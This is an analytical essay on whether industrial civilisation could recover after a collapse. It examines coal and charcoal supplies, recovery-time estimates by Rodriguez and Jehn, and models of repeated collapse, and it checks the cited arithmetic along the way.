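Dartnell is fairly optimistic about mechanical power. In the part of the essay reproduced in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he imagines a society that connects generators to windmills and water wheels, and later builds dams and electric railways. Electric motors could do most of what steam engines did, but they cannot supply the great heat needed to smelt iron, fire bricks or make cement and glass. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but they depend on the climate and could hardly match the temperature inside a blast furnace. He concludes that there are "few good options but to burn stuff".

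Steelworks today melt scrap with electricity, but the windmill would supply little heat. Its 50,000 kilowatt-hours come to 180 gigajoules, about as much heat as seven tonnes of coal. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice (trees cut to the stump every five to fifteen years and left to resprout) supplies as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. So the windmill, which needs gears and copper wire, would give a furnace about as much heat as one hectare of trees. A large dam would supply far more, but survivors would need a good deal of industry before they could build one.

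Wood takes up land, however. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints the end of the essay, where Dartnell explains that a growing population needs more fields and more woodland at the same time. Britain avoided this conflict by mining coal. Replacing the roughly 50 million tons it produced in 1850 with coppice would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, between a fifth and two-fifths of the island.

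Dartnell therefore expects a society without coal to industrialise only in unusually favourable places, such as parts of Scandinavia or Canada with fast rivers and large forests. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his overall answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". It summarises his best option as burning wood for heat and using renewable electricity for power, which would work only if the population was small enough.

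### How much woodland an iron industry needs

Brazil shows that a modern iron industry can run on charcoal. Companies there plant eucalyptus, bake the wood into charcoal and use it in blast furnaces to make several million tonnes of pig iron a year. Lall, impressed by Dartnell's account of this, wrote that "Brazil has the answer".

A rough calculation shows how much land such an industry needs. If a good furnace burns 0.7 tonnes of charcoal for each tonne of iron, and each tonne of charcoal takes four tonnes of wood to make, then each tonne of iron needs 2.8 tonnes of wood. Dartnell puts the yield of ordinary broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's at about 11 tonnes of wood per hectare a year. He thinks fast-growing plants could yield four times as much, but that is probably close to the upper limit.

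| Iron made each year | Wood needed | Land at 11 tonnes per hectare | Land at 44 tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million tonnes (20 kilograms each for 80 million people) | 4.5 million tonnes | 0.4 million hectares | 0.1 million hectares |
| 5 million tonnes (an industry on Brazil's scale) | 14 million tonnes | 1.3 million hectares | 0.3 million hectares |
| 1.8 billion tonnes (equal to the world's steel use in 2019) | 5 billion tonnes | 460 million hectares | 115 million hectares |

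At the lower yield, growing wood for the charcoal in the last row would take more land than the European Union has. But the charcoal in the first row would need only about a tenth of Denmark's area, spread across the world. A small population could therefore make all the iron it wanted with charcoal, especially while it still had scrap. Charcoal also contains very little sulphur, so ironmakers would avoid the problem that may have limited the use of coal in Song China.

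The calculation greatly underestimates how much charcoal early furnaces used for each tonne of iron. Devereaux writes that trees were the largest input to pre-industrial ironmaking, about ten times as large as any other. Brazil's foresters also have chainsaws, lorries, fertiliser and specially bred trees, which they can buy from industries that burn fossil fuels. Brazil is good evidence that charcoal can replace coal in the furnace, but not that a whole country could industrialise on wood.

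Some countries began to industrialise without much coal. MacAskill notes that Argentina and Brazil relied at first mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines on oil. But they could import turbines and engines from countries that had already industrialised with coal, whereas survivors would have only the old machines they could find.

### The coal that is still in the ground

Dartnell's argument is stronger for oil than for coal, because a lot of coal remains near the surface. MacAskill's endnotes give the figures in exajoules, each of which is the energy in about 40 million tonnes of good coal.

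| Coal or other fuel | Exajoules |
|---|---|
| Coal left at the North Antelope Rochelle mine, Wyoming, around 2018 | 24 |
| Energy used worldwide, 1800–1850 | 44 |
| Coal mined worldwide in 2025 | 181 |
| Coal mined worldwide, 2015–2025 | 1,826 |
| Fossil fuels used worldwide, 1800–1980 | 7,400 |
| Coal reserves that surface mines could reach, 2010 | 7,800 |

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives the figures for recent mining. The 44 exajoules almost certainly cover only coal, since most people still burned wood in 1850. A society that used the same amount of coal would also need a great deal of wood. Even so, a single open-cast mine had more than half as much coal as the world burned in the first half of the nineteenth century.

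That mine is a poor reserve to rely on because it is still being mined. Rodriguez reports that it produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. That was about 15 per cent of American coal production. If its share has stayed the same, it produced roughly 12 exajoules of coal between 2019 and 2025, half the amount MacAskill counted. The company may have found more coal or gained access to it, but the example could be out of date within a decade.

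The worldwide total is much less sensitive to mining. Even if all the coal mined since 2010 had come from the 7,800 exajoules near the surface, about two-thirds would be left. The true figure must be higher, because many mines are underground. If half of all coal comes from surface mines, mining at today's rate would use up the rest in about seventy years. Survivors would need about 44 exajoules to repeat the first stage of industrialisation, or about 0.6 per cent of the 2010 figure.

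India's Ministry of Coal (2024) and Turkey's Ministry of Energy and Natural Resources both put world coal reserves, deep and shallow, at about 1.07 trillion tonnes, but both figures come from the same count, made at the end of 2020. Our World in Data's *Coal reserves (anthracite and bituminous)* (2026) still has no later figure for hard coal. Mines produced about 44 billion tonnes from 2021 to 2025, so about 1.03 trillion would remain if nobody had revised the estimates. At the 2025 rate of mining, that would last 114 years. *Coal*, from Germany's raw materials agency (Deutsche Rohstoffagentur), describes coal as the energy resource with the largest reserves in the world.

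### Who could reach it?

A coal reserve is coal that companies can expect to mine under present conditions, which include explosives, diesel and very large excavators. Survivors with shovels could not remove fifty metres of rock to reach a seam, but they might not have to, because an abandoned open-cast mine already has coal exposed along its sides. Some pits would flood once the pumps stopped, and some seams would catch fire. In dry places, people could probably work the edges of a pit with picks and carts for a long time.

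The coal would also have to be near people and farmland. North Antelope Rochelle lies on dry grassland hundreds of kilometres from a navigable river, and its coal would be very expensive to transport without trains. Asia and the Pacific have 43 per cent of the world's reserves, and China mined 52 per cent of the world's coal in 2025. Survivors in northern China, eastern India or parts of Australia might live close to a usable pit.

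Europeans would be less fortunate. Britain, where the first industrialisation began, mined only about 100,000 tonnes of coal in 2025. Most of its remaining coal is deep, and few miners are left to teach others how to reach it. Germany has large open pits close to good farmland and the Rhine, but they produce lignite, a soft brown coal. By the Energy Institute's figures, a tonne of German coal contains only about two-fifths of the energy of a tonne of American coal. Lignite could heat a boiler or a brick kiln, but making iron with it would be hard.

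Further mining would therefore leave survivors fewer places to start again, long before the world ran out of coal. This makes a second collapse more worrying than the first. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. For a first recovery, she guesses that depleted resources and leftover goods together would make progress between half and one and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. Her range includes both a serious delay and a useful head start because so little is known.

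### Expensive fuel and cheap labour

Expensive fuel raises the wage at which an engine becomes cheaper than workers, so survivors far from coal might keep using workers or oxen at wages that would have justified an engine in Britain.

But wood need not be expensive at first. A tonne of dry wood contains about 15 gigajoules. A very wasteful steam engine that turned only 1 per cent of that into work would still deliver about 42 kilowatt-hours. A labourer who works steadily at 75 watts for eight hours does 0.6 kilowatt-hours, so the engine would do about 70 days' labour on a tonne of wood. Someone with an axe and a cart could probably supply that tonne in less than a week if the forest was close. Where land is empty, wood requires little besides the labour of cutting and carrying it, so fuel alone would not make an engine unprofitable. Survivors would more likely lack a good cylinder, or enough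 work to keep the engine in use.

As the population grew, trees would compete with food crops for land, and landowners would charge more for wood. More people competing for the same land would also push wages down. An engine would then cost more to run just as the labour it saved became cheaper. Elvin described a similar mix of expensive materials and cheap labour in late imperial China.

Coal would weaken this link, because a pit takes up far less land than a forest that supplies the same heat. Survivors without coal would have their best chance to mechanise in the first century or two, while wood was cheap, workers were scarce and much of the scrap was still sound. But they would also have the fewest toolmakers then, and the fewest customers for machine-made goods.

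## Estimates of the chance and speed of recovery

If survivors missed the chance to mechanise in their first centuries, they might wait a long time for another. In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari argued that since farming arose several times and industry only once, people would probably return to farming after a collapse but might never return to industry. China and Bengal, he added, had most of what historians usually consider necessary for an industrial revolution, such as manufacturing that used a lot of capital, but did not have one, so Britain may simply have been lucky.

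One reply is that industry spread too fast for anyone else to invent it independently. The first farming societies appeared within about 5,000 years of one another, while British machines reached other continents within decades. If five regions would each have industrialised on their own at random times in a 5,000-year period, the chance that no other region would start within a century of the first is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90 per cent. Historians would therefore probably find only one independent industrial revolution even if every region would eventually have had its own.

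This greatly weakens Jebari's inference, but it doesn't show that industry was likely. The Americas come closest to a separate test. In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill points out that by 1500 societies there had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to industrial technology. Nobody knows, he adds, whether they would ever have developed it. But by then Europeans had also farmed for thousands of years without industry. MacAskill still expects survivors of a collapse to face fewer barriers than any of these societies did, because the survivors would very likely know something about industrial methods.

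### Rodriguez's calculation

Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate in a draft from 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. The draft is about survivors who have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is stable, so most of the calculation is about how long farmers would take to industrialise.

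The first time, they took roughly 10,000 years. Rodriguez assumes that industry has the same small chance of starting in every year, however long people have been farming. If the average wait is T years, then:

chance that industry starts within t years = 1 − e<sup>−t/T</sup>

Her best guess for T, the average wait, is 10,000 years, with a 90 per cent range for the actual wait of 500 to 30,000 years. She meant this to mean that half of all re-runs of history would have industrialised by the time Britain did, but an average wait of 10,000 years gives a 63 per cent chance of industry within 10,000 years. A 50 per cent chance requires an average of about 14,400 years. Her pessimistic guess is an average of 90,000 years, which gives a chance of about 10 per cent, as she intended.

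The slip matters little, because one case is too little evidence to distinguish an average wait of 10,000 years from one of 14,400. A wait of 10,000 years or more would still happen one time in twenty if the true average were 3,300 years, and a wait of 10,000 years or less would happen just as often if it were 195,000.

The constant yearly chance is harder to accept, because it makes farmers with stone hoes as likely to start an industrial revolution in any given year as people who already have blast furnaces and clocks. Survivors who kept ironworking and mills should be much closer to industry than the formula implies.

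Rodriguez then estimates how many times faster than the first farmers the survivors would progress.

| What affects the speed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 | 90 |

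She says in a note that she added the factors, but that would give about 9 to 18, so she must have multiplied them. She rounds the result to between 3 and 90. Dividing 10,000 years by the combined factor gives 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by it gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Institutions have by far the largest effect on the estimate, but Rodriguez calls her view of them very speculative. She reasons that laws, religions and political customs often outlast tools, and that medieval Europe would have progressed much faster if people had understood and applied the scientific method. Without this factor, the best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. Surviving institutions can also do harm, as Egypt's system of landholding did after the Black Death.

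The range of 100 to 3,700 years covers only average waits. If the average was 3,700 years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of waiting more than 11,000. The five factors are probably related, since a group that loses its books may well lose its schools and written laws too. If they were unrelated, all five would rarely be at their lowest together.

### Could anything except extinction prevent recovery?

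Rodriguez next compares these waits with the time until a natural disaster might wipe people out. Because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000. If N is the average number of years until extinction, and both extinction and recovery have a constant yearly chance, then:

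chance that recovery comes first = N / (N + T)

For example, if N is 870,000 and T is 10,000, the chance is 98.9 per cent. Rodriguez does not print this formula, but its results closely match hers.

| Average wait for industry | N = 14,000 years | N = 870,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years (farming and industry both take as long as before) | 4.5% | 74% |
| 10,000 years | 58% | 99% |
| 100 to 3,700 years | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |
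| 1,000 to 33,000 years | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |

The fit is best if the longest waits in the last two rows are 3,333 and 30,000 years, which suggests that she divided by 3 rather than 2.7. Her overall estimate, a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery, comes from the right-hand column. This is defensible because both extinction rates are upper limits, and the longer record gives the tighter limit.

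A more serious problem is that only natural extinction can prevent recovery in the formula. A society with some chance of industrialising every year will succeed if it lasts long enough, and Rodriguez puts its chance at 100 per cent over a billion years. But a society in a lasting economic trap might have no chance in any year. If there was a 20 per cent chance of falling permanently into such a trap, her estimate would drop to between 78 and 80 per cent. A temporary trap that raised the average wait from 10,000 to 100,000 years would lower the chance of recovery only from 99 to 90 per cent.

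Rodriguez acknowledges she may have underestimated the risk of a trap in which farmers grow too little food to experiment. One reader of the draft raised a trap closer to the one Elvin described in China. If fuel and minerals were more expensive the second time, output might never grow faster than the population. If output grew by 0.3 per cent a year and the population by 0.5 per cent, people would get steadily poorer and their labour cheaper.

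We cannot tell from history whether a trap like this could be permanent, because China's lasted a few centuries at most before foreign machines arrived. A permanent trap would have to hold everywhere, since one region that escaped could sell or spread its machines to the others. Rodriguez makes a similar point about survivors who reject technology because they blame it for the catastrophe. Every group would have to keep rejecting it, and forcing the whole world to comply would probably take modern weapons and surveillance.

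A changed climate could affect every region at once, and it is the main reason Rodriguez has become more pessimistic. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. If the average wait rose to 300,000 years, the chance of recovery would be 74 per cent even with the lower extinction rate. MacAskill is less worried. He writes in his endnotes that with 15 degrees of warming, parts of the tropics would for some of the year be too hot for the major food crops to survive, but North America, Europe and China would not. Crops can fail well below those lethal temperatures, though, and early farming seems to have needed a stable climate as well as a mild one.

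Some catastrophes could also destroy crops. One possibility raised in the discussion of the draft is the loss of the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. Of the early farming civilisations, only the one in the Andes could have managed without grasses.

### Adding up the stages of history

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on the collapse of societies, estimates that foragers would need about 5,000 years to reach the level of today's rich countries, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn bases this estimate on the typical length of each of three stages rather than on Britain alone.

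Jehn allows about 2,000 years for the first stage, from foraging to established farming or herding. One source for this figure is a study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations rose and fell over the past 30,000 years. Most populations that shrank took between 100 and 500 years to recover, and the slowest took 2,000. This is indirect evidence, because a population can recover without learning to farm. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder's work is more relevant, as she found that about 2,000 years passed in the Near East between the first attempts at farming and a settled farming economy.

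The second stage, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society, takes about 2,500 years. Wand and Hoyer used Seshat, a large database of past societies, to trace government, population and other signs of complexity in 23 regions. They found that complexity typically grew for about that long and then levelled off.

For the third stage, Jehn looked at the share of workers in farming, which began to fall around 1500 in the countries that industrialised. They took about 500 years to reach their present level, 300 of slow change and 200 of fast change. China later cut its share from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could copy and buy from countries that already had industry. Jehn thinks survivors would need the full 500 years because they would have no such help.

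The third figure is the weakest, because it comes only from countries that succeeded. Song China had a highly developed economy by 1100 but had not industrialised seven centuries later. Jehn points out that no real society went through all three stages in 5,000 years. Even the step from farming to industry took about twice that long, partly because societies could stay at the same level of complexity for centuries. Jehn's total is therefore an estimate of how long recovery takes in good conditions. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely within a few thousand years, but is quite uncertain whether people would get any further.

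Rodriguez's best guess is shorter mainly because she expects farming to return almost at once and survivors to benefit from what they inherit. A reader of her draft was even more optimistic, guessing that it would take 100 years to reach the level of ancient Athens and another 100 to reach industry. The reader thought the first industrialisation took so long because people had to invent everything, and that Athenians with diagrams and old machines to copy could have industrialised in a century.

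| Estimate | Starting point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of Rodriguez's draft | Foraging | About 200 |
| Rodriguez, best guess | Foraging | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic | Foraging | 1,000 to 33,000 |
| Jehn | Foraging | 3,400 to 8,500 |
| Jehn, third stage only | Complex pre-industrial society | About 500 |

Athens is an awkward example for the optimists because probably around a third of its people were enslaved, according to MacAskill's endnotes, so its workshop owners might have had little reason to buy the machines in the diagrams. The reader expected governments to pay for the machines anyway, to get cannon and eventually bombers. That could well happen, since a ruler at war may not care whether a machine is cheaper than hand labour, but a cannon foundry does not by itself produce lasting growth in output per person.

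The estimates also have different end points. Rodriguez uses recovery to mean a return to roughly today's technology, but a society could have powered machinery and continuing growth long before that. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that researchers have no standard definition of recovery. It proposes counting a civilisation as recovered when it regains technology powerful enough to cause its own collapse. By that definition, a society with factories and railways but no nuclear weapons or equally dangerous technology might not have recovered.

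Sienicki and Sienicki separate how long a collapse lasts from whether people can reverse it. Jehn's 5,000 years is an estimate of duration only, and a collapse that long may still be reversible. It becomes irreversible only when people permanently lose the conditions they need for recovery. Rodriguez's formula cannot make this distinction, because in it the chance of recovery depends only on the lengths of the two waits.

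### What researchers conclude

Most researchers who have given an overall opinion think that recovery is likely. Ord has said he thinks a second start would be easier and faster than the first, even with depleted resources. Another writer on the subject remembers MacAskill putting the odds of recovery at about 95 per cent if survivors have coal that is easy to reach and about 90 per cent if they don't. A Happier World, summarising MacAskill's chapter, also expects people to industrialise again, though it could take centuries.

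Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely but says nobody can rule it out. In a comment on the summary by A Happier World, Belfield argued that the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. For example, a society could regain its factories and still rely on forced labour.

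These judgements are not independent. Belfield and Rodriguez worked together, Rodriguez wrote her draft under Dartnell's supervision, and MacAskill advised her. The judgements also rest on much the same evidence about books, scrap and coal. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than if separate groups had reached the same answer by different methods.

A dissenting essay, *Irrecoverable collapse*, questions whether the population would grow back at all. It draws on work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that the rapid growth of recent centuries was not automatic. Geruso and Spears add that technological progress depends on having enough people. If 80 million survivors had so few children that each generation was a tenth smaller than the last, fewer than 10 million people would be left after 20 generations, or about 500 years.

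This could happen, but a collapse would remove much of what keeps birth rates low today. The forecast that MacAskill prefers, in which the world's population shrinks later this century, assumes that more women will get an education and contraceptives. Survivors would soon run out of factory-made contraceptives, and most would have little schooling. Groups that had more children would also make up a growing share of the population. The point about progress is stronger, since even a growing population might take centuries to become large enough to support many specialists.

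### Collapsing more than once

A society that recovered could collapse again. MacAskill uses an example to show why the first collapse should make people more worried about a second. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that advanced civilisation is sturdy, with a 1 per cent risk of collapse per century, and a 10 per cent chance that it is fragile, with a 40 per cent risk. The overall risk per century is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 per cent.

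Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that civilisation is fragile, with a 40 per cent risk of collapse per century, and a 90 per cent chance that it is sturdy, with a 1 per cent risk. If it then collapses, the chance that it was fragile rises to 4 ÷ 4.9, or about 82 per cent. Once people have regained today's technology, the risk of another collapse in the following century is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 40, or about 33 per cent. MacAskill says that more realistic starting beliefs would change less. The cause of the collapse would also matter, because an asteroid strike reveals little about whether people can live safely with their own weapons.

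Each attempt would also use up some of the coal, phosphorus and metal that the next one would need. If the chance of recovery stayed at 90 per cent, the chance of recovering from three collapses in a row would be 73 per cent. If depletion cut the chance of recovery to 70 per cent after the second collapse and 40 per cent after the third, the chance of recovering from all three would be only 25 per cent. A billion habitable years would then be of little use, because resources would run out much sooner.

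*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates repeated collapse in ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. A civilisation uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then stays inactive for a fixed number of years before regaining part of the original stock.

In one of these futures, a society starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is inactive for 100 years, then regains a tenth of its original stock, which lasts 24 years before the next collapse. This cycle repeats, and by the end the society has been active for about 384 years, close to the simulation's average of 381. If it regained half of its original stock each time, it would be active for 600 years, while halving the delay instead would give 480. The paper likewise finds that how much a society recovers usually matters more than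 how soon.

Seven of the ten modelled futures collapsed in every run, but this is not evidence that a real civilisation would collapse. Most of the settings, including recovery delays of up to 100 years, were chosen to fit a story about each future rather than measured. A delay always ends on schedule, so the model cannot represent a society that never rebuilds.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* presents a calculator that lets users set the chance of recovery. They enter the chances of moving between extinction, pre-industrial life, industry, a stage with weapons that can destroy civilisation, and settlements on other planets. The calculator then works out how likely people are to settle other star systems eventually, however many collapses happen on the way.

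The author tentatively puts the chance at 52 per cent today and 23 per cent after a fall to pre-industrial life, so such a collapse would do a little more than half as much damage as extinction. The author warns against taking these numbers too seriously. They also combine two dangers, since people might never rebuild industry, or might rebuild it and then destroy themselves. The chance is still only 27 per cent after a fall that left industry intact, so in this example most of the loss comes from having to survive the dangerous stage again, and very little from the difficulty of reindustrialising.
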